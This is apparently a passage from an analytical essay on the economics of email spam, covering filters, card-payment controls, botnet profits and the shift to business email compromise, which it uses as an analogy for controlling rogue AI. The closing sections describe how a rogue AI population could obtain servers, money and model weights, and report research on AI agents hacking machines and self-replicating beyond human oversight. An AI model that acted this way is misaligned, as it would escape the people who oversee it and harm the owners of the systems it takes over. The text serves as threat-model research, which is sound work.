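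Edwards and colleagues cite a fall in pharmaceutical spam, which is better evidence of an effect on spam itself. It can't show how much Visa's new rules and the first wave of complaints each contributed.

Criminals in general still have access to card payments. PaymentsJournal's *How an Online Shopping Scam Ran Over 20000 Fake Stores* describes a criminal network, BogusBazaar, that took money through PayPal, Stripe and card processors. Some customers received cheap counterfeits and others nothing. A Mastercard official quoted in PYMNTS's *iOffer Putting A Dent In The $1.5T Counterfeit Goods Business* called fake pharmaceuticals a growing part of the counterfeit trade. Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* says the problem of fraudulent merchants has "changed and worsened in recent years".

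Governments and card networks are still responding to the tricks that pharmacy programmes used in 2012. The British security think tank RUSI (2019) recommended that the UK's financial regulator consider reviewing how well financial institutions detect merchants who launder sales through other accounts. Visa introduced another programme for high-risk merchants in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026, according to its *Driving fraud down in Asia Pacific*. Payment controls are therefore a form of suppression, like filters.

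### Should card companies act as judges?

Payment controls were quick partly because no court was involved, and *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) objects to them for that reason. Under pressure from the White House, the main payment companies and trademark and copyright owners agreed in 2011 on a common procedure for complaints, which the IACC runs through an online system called RogueBlock. Once an owner has filed a complaint with the required evidence, the accused merchant has to prove its innocence to the payment company or the acquiring bank, whereas in a lawsuit the accuser would have to prove the case.

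A merchant who loses can ask for a review, but only from the payment company, and the agreement doesn't specify what the review must involve. Another clause allows the payment company to cut off a merchant that has produced credible evidence in its defence, if the complaining owner agrees to cover any legal costs. Bridy argues that this encourages payment companies to block too much, particularly since large brands are valuable customers.

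The same power works against organisations that sell nothing illegal. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. No court had ordered this or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue.

Defenders of the 2011 procedure can point to its limits and safeguards. Payment companies have to block only a merchant's sales to American cardholders, so sales that are legal elsewhere can continue. Each trademark or copyright owner can file at most 25 complaints a month. A merchant can still sue for breach of contract. By October 2012, no merchant had disputed a complaint made through the procedure.

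The absence of disputes is hard to interpret. Nearly all the accused merchants may have been guilty, which is likely for shops that sell Viagra through botnets. Or honest merchants may have thought it was a waste of time to appeal to the company that had just cut them off. A lawsuit isn't much of a remedy either for a business that can't take payments while it waits. Visa and Mastercard cut off the Russian music site AllofMP3 in 2006, when it was operating legally under Russian law. Its operator won a breach-of-contract case in Russia the following year, but the site had already shut down.

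Bridy proposes a right of review by a neutral third party with legal expertise. Holding the review before closing an account would give pirated-software sellers the extra weeks of sales that the 2011 campaign denied them, but holding it afterward would leave a wrongly accused merchant without card payments until it won.

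## What keeps spam at its present level, and what does that cost?

Any kind of commercial spam survives as long as a million messages bring in more than they cost to send. Filters reduced how many sales a spammer could expect from those messages, and payment controls reduced what the sales were worth, but sending stayed extremely cheap.

### Why a better filter can lead to more spam

A spammer's profit on a million messages is

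$$1{,}000{,}000 \times d \times s \times v - C$$

Here $d$ is the share of messages that reach an inbox, $s$ is the number of sales per inbox message, $v$ is the profit on each sale, and $C$ is the cost of sending a million messages.

If a new filter halves $d$, it halves the spammer's income per message, but the spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many messages. In an example from MailChannels, an anti-spam company, filters stop 90% of spam and a million messages bring in $5,000. The company's figures imply a sending cost of $100 per million. The last row of the table extends the example to the point where profit falls to zero.

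| Spam blocked | Messages needed to bring in $5,000 | Cost of sending them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 million | $100 | $4,900 |
| 95% | 2 million | $200 | $4,800 |
| 99% | 10 million | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 99.8% | 50 million | $5,000 | Nothing |

In every row, 100,000 messages reach an inbox, so readers notice no improvement, while mail servers have to handle up to fifty times as much spam. Once filters block more than 99.8%, each extra message loses money and the spammer has no reason to send any. The total volume of spam is therefore a misleading measure of these filters, because it keeps rising until they are close to making spam unprofitable.

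Not every spammer would respond this way. One who already uses a botnet's full capacity can't send more, so they earn less. But a spammer with spare capacity and fixed costs, such as programmers' wages, has to send more to cover them.

### What 350 million pharmacy emails earned

The $5,000 in that example is far more than researchers found when they measured a real campaign. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) used relays they ran inside the Storm botnet to change the links in some of its spam so that they led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Storm would have sent the messages anyway, so nobody received extra spam. The copied site worked normally until a customer clicked "Checkout" and got an error page. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, although some customers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused.

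The table shows the results for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Per million messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 1,000,000 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 238,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

Blocklists probably explain much of the loss at the first step. Of the infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one large blocklist, and most of those were already on it before they received their instructions.

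The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each. A spammer who kept half as commission would have made about $50 per sale, or $4 per million messages sent. With so few sales, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $3 to $6.

Renting a botnet cost much more than that. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of just under $80 per million messages. dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, which discusses work by economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, gives a later price of $20 to $50 per million. Renting the Cutwail botnet cost about $33 per million, so a campaign like Storm's would have lost $29 on every million messages and needed eight times as many sales to break even.

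These figures come from different botnets and different years, and Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against using their conversion rate in other contexts, so the exact loss is unreliable. But the gap is wide enough that an ordinary spammer who rented a botnet to sell pills this way would probably have lost money.

Storm made one sale per 12.4 million messages sent, or one per three million messages that mail servers accepted. The second figure is often quoted, and Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) mistakenly applies it to messages sent.

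### Who could still make money

The owners of the Storm botnet could send spam without paying rent for it. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, because it used almost the same mix of addresses as the spam that spread Storm's malware. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest earned at the same rate, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy took its half. They thought the main cost was the wages of "two or three good programmers".

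Spammers could also afford the market price for a botnet if they made more money from each victim. At Storm's rate of 0.08 sales per million emails and a price of $33 per million, a spammer would need to make about $410 per sale to cover the botnet. Few people spend that much on pills from a stranger, but a fraud that empties a bank account can bring in far more.

Some of Storm's income probably also depended on poorly protected mailboxes. Gmail let about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts, Yahoo let in about one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. If every recipient had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits. Most visitors must have had weaker filters or found the message in their junk folders.

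Kanich and colleagues also found a large group of smaller mail domains with no apparent defence against spam. Users in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded most often and those in the United States least often, which the researchers attributed mostly to filtering and user education. If they were right, sales to poorly protected users paid for spam that everybody's servers had to handle. Rogue AIs might similarly survive by using the hosting companies with the weakest checks, however strict the others were.

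Storm also used spam to recruit machines. Some of its messages offered an electronic postcard that was really its malware, which Kanich and colleagues replaced with a harmless program. In one such campaign, about 84 million messages led 316 people to run the program. This rate of nearly four per million was almost 50 times the pharmacy's. Kanich and colleagues estimated that these campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day to the botnet, which was also losing machines.

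In the model, spammers stop when sending spam is no longer profitable. The same limit would apply to rogue AIs that had to pay for their own servers. It would apply much less to those that broke into other people's computers, because the cost $C$ would be close to zero, as it was for the Storm botnet's owners.

### How much spam is there?

No single data series covers the years since spam's peak. Motherboard's *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam* cites an alliance of internet providers that put "abusive email" at 88% to 90% of all email around 2010. Kaspersky put spam's share at 56.63% in 2017, in Securelist's *Spam and phishing in 2017*, and at 44.99% in 2025. The alliance and Kaspersky measure different mail, and Kaspersky's count can include scams, phishing and malware, so some of the fall between 2010 and 2017 may reflect the change of source.

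Percentages also understate changes when most email is spam, so the last column of the next table shows the number of spam messages per 100 other messages.

| Year | Spam's share of email | Spam per 100 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | 88% | 733 |
| 2017 | 56.63% | 131 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 82 |

If the sources are comparable, spam fell by about half as a share of email and by almost nine-tenths relative to other mail. The two measures also diverged when the Rustock botnet's servers were seized in 2011. Conversable Economist quotes Rao and Reiley as saying that spam fell by a third and all email by a quarter, which implies that spam's share of email fell only from 75% to 67%.

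Spam's share of email can also fall because people send more legitimate mail. Between 2017 and 2025, spam fell by 37% relative to other mail. If other mail grew by more than 60% in those years, the number of spam messages went up.

The Pew Research Center (2003) guessed that people sent well over 30 billion emails a day and that almost half were junk. Kaspersky's share for 2025 is similar, but the volume of junk is now much larger. Pew's guess implies roughly 15 billion junk messages a day worldwide, and Gmail alone now blocks about 14 billion a day.

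Estimates of the worldwide total disagree too. Kanich and colleagues cite more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. For 2012, Rao and Reiley used about 90 billion a day, but Symantec's monthly total of just under a trillion is about 33 billion a day.

Estimates of how much spam has changed can depend on who is counting. When the Necurs botnet went quiet just before Christmas 2016, one measure of the world's spam fell by more than half. Deccan Chronicle's *2017 witnessed 5,000-fold decrease in largest spam botnet mailings* reports that Kaspersky's traps caught over 35 million fraudulent messages in December and fewer than 7,000 in March. Yet Kaspersky's figure for spam as a share of all email fell only from 59.9% to almost 56%. If spam had halved while other mail stayed the same, the share would have dropped to about 43%.

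For 2026, the available figures come from individual providers. The Russian service Mail blocked more than 12 billion spam and malicious messages in the first half of the year, 14% fewer than before, according to CNews' *Спама стало меньше, но новых угроз — больше* (2026). CNews' *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г* (2026) reports that spam on the service fell by a third in the third quarter, while total mail rose by 12%. Figures from one Russian provider can't show what happened worldwide, but the decline fits Kaspersky's longer trend.

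### What spam costs the people who receive it

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of spam, almost $20 billion a year. This figure includes the value of the time people spent on spam that reached them and the cost of blocking the rest.

For the first part, they assumed that 1.2% of 90 billion daily spam messages got past the filters, that each took five seconds to deal with, and that an hour was worth $25. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British website critical of the estimate, reconstructed the calculation:

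$$90\ \text{billion} \times 0.012 \times 365 \times \frac{5}{3600} \times \$25 \approx \$13.7\ \text{billion}$$

The other part came to $6.5 billion for software, hardware, staff and extra server capacity. Rao and Reiley based that figure on work by the consultancy Ferris Research.

An earlier draft started from 50 billion spam messages a day, with 1.8% to 3% getting through, which gives $11 billion to $19 billion by the same arithmetic. The published version starts from more spam but assumes better filters, so the two changes largely cancel out.

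It isn't clear whose costs these are. The article's abstract says that "American firms and consumers" bear them, but a passage quoted by Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, gives about $20 billion as the worldwide total. As Stop Junk Mail pointed out, the calculation multiplies the whole world's spam by an American wage of $25 an hour. It therefore overstates the time lost by Americans. It probably overstates the world's loss too, because most of the world earns less than that.

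The five-second figure affects the total even more. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) that he had asked around and thought one second was closer, which would cut the value of users' time to $2.8 billion. Nucleus Research's *Spam the repeat offender* (2007) used 16 seconds, which would raise it to about $44 billion. Adding the $6.5 billion for defence puts the total anywhere from about $9 billion to $50 billion.

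Stop Junk Mail rejects putting a dollar value on this time at all. It argues that even if all the spam had gone to Americans, each user would have spent about 22 seconds a day on it, worth 15 cents, and nobody would have earned an extra 15 cents without the spam. This is a fair objection to treating the $13.7 billion as lost output. It doesn't show that the time was worth nothing, since people also value their free time and an interruption can do more harm than using up a few seconds.

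Rao and Reiley mention the harm from wanted messages that land in the junk folder, but neither part of their total includes it. Motherboard cites a 2011 estimate by Osterman Research that such mistakes cost American businesses $10 billion a year, but adds that numbers from security firms are "generally suspect". Its writer checked a spam folder and found that just over half of the messages weren't spam. Most of those were daily-deal advertisements, which the writer presumably didn't need.

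### A hundred dollars lost for every dollar earned

Spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, according to Rao and Reiley's abstract, which makes spam's cost to other people about 100 times that income. Hern and Gans both give the income as $300 million, which would make the cost about 67 times the income. For comparison, Hern reports that Rao and Reiley put the costs of car theft at roughly $10 billion and the thieves' income at $1 billion.

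*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), reached a similar ratio from much smaller numbers. They estimated that the botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on spam prevention. If the rest of the spam earned money at the same rate, botnet owners made about $8 million in total, and defenders spent over 120 times as much.

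The two estimates agree partly by coincidence, because Anderson and colleagues counted what botnet owners earned and what defenders spent, while Rao and Reiley counted the shops' total sales and added users' time. Still, both calculations suggest that defenders lose far more than spammers gain, so paying every spammer to stop would have cost less than spam did, provided the payments didn't attract new spammers.

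Anderson and colleagues concluded that society should spend less on protecting itself in advance and more on catching criminals. They gave much the same advice in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), although they had added newer crimes such as business email compromise.

Nobody seems to have updated Rao and Reiley's total for spam, but a rough estimate for one person is possible. Nucleus Research put the cost at $712 a year for an office worker who received 21 spam messages a day in 2007. Stop Junk Mail's 15 cents a day comes to about $56 a year. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam. At 0.1%, somebody who receives 50 messages a day would see one spam message every 20 days. Spending five seconds on each would take about 63 cents' worth of time a year.

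This estimate relies on Google's own count and excludes time spent checking the junk folder and any losses to fraud. But with good filters, most people now spend very little time deleting spam, so most of the remaining cost probably comes from defence.

Besides filtering, that defence has many other costs for providers, including policing new accounts. Yahoo received an average of 2.5 million requests for new accounts a day in 2011, according to the passages that Conversable Economist quotes. It deactivated a quarter of the accounts immediately because the sign-ups looked suspicious, and another quarter within a week because of the mail they sent.

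### How spam helped the largest mail providers

Yahoo, Microsoft and Google together had 55% of the webmail market in 2006 and nearly 85% in 2012. According to Digitopoly, Rao and Reiley think that good spam filters helped the companies gain this share, and that the filters benefited from the companies' size. Large free mailboxes and the companies' other services also attracted users.

An email provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new spam campaign sooner than a small provider does, and collects more complaints that it can use to improve its filter. Better filtering then attracts more users, who supply more complaints. A small provider can buy a commercial filter, but it has less mail of its own to learn from.

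Spam defences have also made it harder to run a private mail server. In the 1990s, anyone with a home connection and some technical skill could send mail directly to anyone else. Port blocking and blocklists now prevent this on many home connections. People who rent a server still have to set up authentication correctly and build a reputation from a handful of messages a day. Each of these controls makes sense as a defence against botnets, but together they push honest people towards a few large companies.

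These companies have only limited reasons to end spam, because the market rewards suppressing it much more reliably than eliminating it. A provider that filters better than its rivals can win their users, but if it helped to stop spam at the source, its rivals would benefit just as much. Gans adds that security companies make their money from the conflict and would not want a permanent solution. This doesn't mean that anyone deliberately keeps spam going, and Microsoft spent money on taking down botnets.

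### Is the result a stable equilibrium?

Two sides are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing what it does. The equilibrium is stable if the two sides return to it after a disturbance.

Spam has some of these properties. When filters get worse, more campaigns become profitable and volume rises, but users complain more and defenders retrain their filters. When defenders raise spammers' costs, the least profitable spammers leave the business. Spam volume also recovered after most botnet takedowns.

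But the level to which spam returns has fallen, with spam's share of email roughly halving since 2010. The types of spam also keep changing. CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 spammers increasingly replaced mass mailings with small, targeted ones.

Those messages can be harder to stop. The September 2026 *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven filtering products. The phishing seen in the test came from authenticated or plausible senders and used links that looked harmless to automated scanners. The danger often appeared only after a redirect or a browser check. Each of these messages counts the same as an advertisement for pills in a total of messages, so harm can increase even as the total falls.

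The balance also lasts only while defenders keep paying for it. Rao and Reiley estimated that without anti-spam technology, users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They warn against taking that number literally, because most people would give up on email first. Gans therefore describes the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of a system in which strangers can write to you.

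"Stable equilibrium" is therefore too strong a description. Spam is endemic, and so far it has responded to disturbances gradually enough for defenders to keep up. Its level has fallen slowly under constant pressure, but the break-even model does not guarantee that it won't rise again. Language models make it cheaper to write a convincing message to each recipient, which raises $s$, and fraud raises $v$. Either change could make some campaigns profitable again at a delivery rate that would have been too low for Storm's pharmacy campaign to make money.

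## Did the harm shrink, or did it move to fraud and other channels?

Spam fell from about 57% of email in 2017 to 45% in 2025. Over the same period, the yearly losses that victims reported to the FBI from one kind of email fraud rose from $676 million to just over $3 billion. Spam controls may have pushed criminals into fraud, or online fraud may have grown for unrelated reasons.

### A fraud that needs only one reader

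In business email compromise (BEC), a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades someone to send a payment to the wrong account. The fraudster may break into a real mailbox or only imitate one. According to the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report*, fraudsters in 2013 usually posed as a chief executive or finance chief requesting a wire transfer. Later they also impersonated suppliers and lawyers, targeted house purchases, asked for gift cards, and told payroll departments to send an employee's wages to a new account.

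The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes two linked cases. In March 2025, someone in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email, apparently from the company handling the sale, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The victim complained to the FBI, which arranged for the bank to freeze the receiving account. In April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze allowed the city's bank to recall the money.

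### Why filters favour expensive messages

Filters learn from copies, because a provider can block the rest of a campaign once some recipients have reported it. Suppose a provider recognises a campaign after $n$ messages have reached inboxes. The sender's income is then about

$$n \times s \times v$$

where $s$ is again the number of sales (or victims) per inbox message and $v$ is the profit on each. Sending more copies no longer helps, so the sender can earn more only by raising $s$ or $v$.

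Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider needs 1,000 messages to recognise a campaign and one reader in 10,000 responds. A pill seller who makes $50 per sale can expect $5 from the campaign, so can spend up to half a cent on each message. A fraudster who takes $50,000 per victim can expect $5,000, so can spend up to $5 on each message. That is enough for some research into who approves a company's invoices, and language models have made both the research and the writing much cheaper.

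A message to one accountant is also hard for a filter to catch, because it may contain no link, no attachment and nothing that resembles an advertisement. Sender checks don't help much either. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026), the security company Fortra says that 69% of the BEC attacks it observed came from free webmail accounts, whose mail passes authentication and is hard to block.

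A fraud worth $50,000 would attract criminals even if nobody filtered email. Filters make bulk spam less profitable, which makes such fraud relatively more attractive, but they don't create the opportunity for it.

Targeted fraud can also be sent in bulk. Fortra estimates that a gang it calls Scripted Sparrow sends up to 6 million highly targeted emails a month. The emails go to accounts payable staff and contain an invoice for executive coaching, below a forged exchange in which a manager appears to approve it. The average wire transfer requested in business email compromise fraud in late 2025 was $50,297. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned $4 per million emails, so a spammer would have had to send more than 12 billion of them to earn $50,297.

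### Fraud losses beside the spam share

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, mostly Americans. The table shows IC3's BEC figures beside Kaspersky's spam figures, which cover five of the years. The loss figures for 2016 and 2017 come from WeLiveSecurity (2018), and the later ones come from the FBI's annual reports, including the *2018 Internet Crime Report* and the *2022 Internet Crime Report*. The spam figures for 2018 to 2020 come from Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2018*, *Spam and phishing in 2019* and *Spam and phishing in 2020*.

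| Year | Spam's share of email | BEC complaints | Reported BEC losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | about 12,000 | $360 million | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 56.63% | 15,690 | $676 million | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 52.48% | 20,373 | over $1.2 billion | over $58,000 |
| 2019 | 56.51% | 23,775 | $1.78 billion | $75,000 |
| 2020 | 50.37% | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | — | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
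| 2022 | — | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | — | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | — | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Between 2017 and 2025, the number of business email compromise (BEC) complaints rose by 58% and the average loss nearly tripled, before allowing for inflation. Most of the rise in the average loss came before 2021. BEC is still growing, but much more slowly than in the 2010s.

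Spam's share of email fell over the period as a whole while losses from business email compromise (BEC) rose, although both went up between 2018 and 2019. Any crime that has grown since 2017 would show the same long-run pattern, so we can't tell from the table whether less spam led to more fraud.

The FBI estimated that only 15% of American victims of internet fraud report their losses (Ausick, 2017, *Internet Crime Cost Americans $1.3 Billion in 2016*). Krebs on Security (2017) applied that rate to business email compromise (BEC) and estimated that actual losses in 2016 were about $2.4 billion, rather than the reported $360 million. This assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, which is doubtful. Of the BEC attacks Fortra saw in late 2025, 59% asked for gift cards, and even the average wire transfer request was less than half the average loss reported to the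 FBI. Victims probably report small losses less often.

Better reporting could also explain part of the growth. If the true figure for 2016 was $2.4 billion, the reported total for 2025 is only about a quarter higher, although some victims still don't report their losses. Victims have had a better reason to report since February 2018, when the FBI set up a team to help banks freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 thefts of various kinds, in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion, and had 58% of the money frozen. Businesses that have lost a large sum have the most to gain from calling the team, so it may have raised the average reported loss as well as the number of complaints.

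Even so, reported losses from business email compromise in 2025 were about 15 times the $200 million a year that Rao and Reiley estimate spammers and their shops took in worldwide. The shops also usually delivered something in return.

### From selling pills to delivering malware

Botnet operators had other ways to make money when advertising became less profitable. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) lists what a criminal can get from one infected computer. Its internet address can be used to send spam, its processor can mine cryptocurrency, its storage can hold a scam website, and its owner's typing reveals passwords and card numbers. Criminals also sell these resources to one another. A spammer who works on commission owns no stock, so he can easily leave a failing pharmacy programme for another trade.

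Necurs is the clearest case among the large spam botnets. In 2016, the malware it sent out included Dridex, which steals bank logins, and the ransomware Locky. Emotet developed in the other direction, from banking malware into a service that sent spam to install other gangs' programs. One of these, TrickBot, let ransomware gangs into company networks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes spam campaigns in 2019 that delivered TrickBot, ransomware and programs that give a criminal remote control of a computer.

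Controls on card payments may have encouraged this change, since ransomware gangs don't need an acquiring bank. But these controls can't be the only cause, because Storm was already using spam to spread its own malware in 2008, before Visa tightened its rules.

Not all ransomware is harm that moved out of spam, either. According to the FBI's report for 2019, criminals also commonly break in through the software that lets employees use their work computers from home. An expert at Kaspersky says that one in ten attacks on businesses starts with phishing. The number of malicious attachments has not risen steadily either. Kaspersky detected 184 million in 2020 and 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted ones in 2025.

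### Texts, calls and social media

Some fraud has moved to channels that email filters don't cover. Crane Authentication, which supplies data to APWG, reported that its detections of fraud by text message were growing by 30% to 40% every quarter in 2025, enough to roughly triple or quadruple in a year. Matthew Harris, a product manager there, said that texts let fraudsters "bypass email filters". ZeroFox, another contributor, found that threats increased on every social media platform it monitored in every quarter of 2025, by between 51% and 843%. The 843% rise may partly reflect changes in what the company was monitoring. Both companies sell protection against these threats.

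Other frauds start with an email and continue elsewhere. Kaspersky describes investment scams in which an email leads to a website that asks for contact details, and a criminal then phones the victim. Some messages hide a phishing link in a QR code, so the victim opens it on a phone that may be less well protected than an office computer. However, APWG reported that detections of malicious QR codes fell by 9% in the last quarter of 2025.

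The largest losses now come from investment fraud. In the FBI's figures, these losses rose from $336 million in 2020 to $8.6 billion in 2025, including $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency schemes. The scammers typically make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, move the conversation to a messaging service, and show the victim fake profits on a fake trading site. Losses from fake technical support, which often involves a phone call, grew from $54 million in 2019 to $2.1 billion in 2025.

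### Did spam controls cause the move?

The case for displacement is strongest for botnet operators and the people who rented from them. They already had infected computers, mailing lists and contacts, and pharmacy spam became less profitable as filters and payment controls improved. Thomas and colleagues also cite research on a botnet that manipulated search results. Its operators switched to different kinds of products as market conditions changed. We should expect spammers to respond similarly to falling income.

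Displacement is a much weaker explanation for investment fraud. The FBI attributes the cryptocurrency schemes largely to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to talk to victims. This is a different business from renting a botnet to sell pills, and there is no evidence that spammers founded it. The timing doesn't fit well either. Symantec's monthly spam total had fallen by more than four-fifths by 2012, while reported losses from investment fraud rose sharply only after 2020. Cryptocurrency, smartphones and dating apps would have created opportunities for fraud even if spam filters had never improved.

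Email also remains attractive to fraudsters. In 2024 it was the most common way for scammers to contact American consumers, for the second year in a row, according to the FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency. Another method must therefore have led in 2022. Email's rise to first place is evidence against the idea that filters are steadily driving fraud out of email, but only modest evidence, because the ranking measures how scammers reached people and not how much money people lost through each method.

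Growth outside email can't settle the question, because it would be expected under either explanation. A better test would compare customers of a mail provider that tightened its filters on a known date with customers of other providers, and measure how much fraud each group later encountered by text and telephone. Records of what individual spammers did after their programmes closed would also help. Without such evidence, the most plausible reading is that controls moved some spammers and botnets into more harmful work, but most of the growth in reported fraud losses had other causes.

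Why fraud grew matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use spam as a precedent, though it makes little difference to the people who lose money. If fraud grew independently, suppressing spam was a success in its own area, but if spam controls pushed the harm into fraud, some of that fraud should count against suppression.

### What a count of attacks leaves out

APWG observed 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. It counts each distinct phishing website as one attack, regardless of how many emails link to it or how many people lose money through it.

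Filters also make phishing harder to count. APWG relies partly on people forwarding suspicious emails, and it warns that mail systems now block many of these reports because they contain the same harmful links as the original messages. The number of phishing email campaigns it recorded fell by 45% in one quarter, from 81,710 to 45,355. Between October and December, monthly campaigns fell by 13% while phishing sites rose by 10%. Blocked reports therefore probably explain at least part of the decline in recorded campaigns. The yearly total of sites may also be too low, since the blocking affects people who send in links as well.

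The FBI's figures show more directly that damage can rise even when the number of attacks doesn't. Phishing and spoofing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. Reported losses nearly quadrupled in 2024 to $70 million, according to the email security company Abnormal AI, and reached $216 million in 2025. The average loss per complaint tripled in 2025, from about $360 to about $1,130. The category also includes texts and phone calls, and a few very large thefts could account for much of the increase in losses.

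Loss figures can also mislead. Victims reported 3,611 ransomware attacks to IC3 in 2025, with losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. The FBI warns that the total normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of repairs, and that some victims report no loss. A hospital that refuses to pay a ransom and cancels operations for a week could add nothing to that total.

Counting rogue AIs would raise the same problems. Controls might remove the careless systems and leave fewer that each steal more money or computing power, so the population could shrink while the damage grew. Investigators could also lose evidence if security software deleted every copy of a rogue system before anyone sent them one.

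## Which controls on spam have a counterpart for rogue AI?

Each control on spam made one of the spammer's resources scarcer or less useful. A rogue AI population would need a model, computers to run it on, money for whatever it couldn't steal, and accounts with the companies that supply these things. Finding the counterparts requires knowing who supplies each resource and how quickly a rogue AI could find another supplier.

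Which controls work depends largely on where the model runs. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, each about 50 kilobytes of text, can upload themselves to a new server in about a second, but the AI company whose model they use can refuse to answer them. A rogue AI that carries its own open-weight model doesn't need any AI company's cooperation, but it needs much better hardware, and its files can be a million times larger.

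Nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI could replace what it lost, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on how these services work and how fast spammers replaced what they lost.

| Resource | Who could withhold it | Nearest equivalent in spam | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a company's model | The AI company | Webmail account | Minutes to hours, if another company accepts the agent |
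| Downloaded open-weight model | Nobody, once it is public | Bulk-mail software | No need to replace it while any copy survives |
| Rented server | Hosting company | Web server | Minutes to hours |
| Hijacked computer | Its owner or internet provider | Infected computer in a botnet | Hours to days |
| Bank account or card | Bank or card network | Merchant account | Days to weeks |
| Cryptocurrency | Exchanges, in part | Bitcoin, which few spam customers would use | Minutes |

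### How close are AI systems to replicating on their own?

In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, copy model files out of a protected system, start copies elsewhere and keep them running. UK AISI, a British government institute, ran the tests on five leading models in a sealed environment with simulated payment processors and cloud providers, and found no credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

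*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research organisation Palisade in May 2026, tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy of a model there, together with the agent's own instructions. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none, while their successors Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 81% and 33%. These closed models copied the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own. A Qwen model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip also succeeded in 33% of attempts. A finished copy could go on to attack another machine.

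Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without human help. The description is fair, but worms can do a lot of damage without a planner.

Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a self-replicating AI could run on cheap household devices. They built a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports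 that the small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers launched the agents with their own software, instructed them to spread, and gave them target devices that required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept much of this, since they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiment is good evidence that models can do the setup work on a new device, but very weak evidence about how many real devices they could get into.

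It would be much easier for a rogue AI to start on an AI company's own computers, because the model, hardware and accounts are already there. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't make such a deployment highly robust against security and monitoring, but expected that to change substantially within months.

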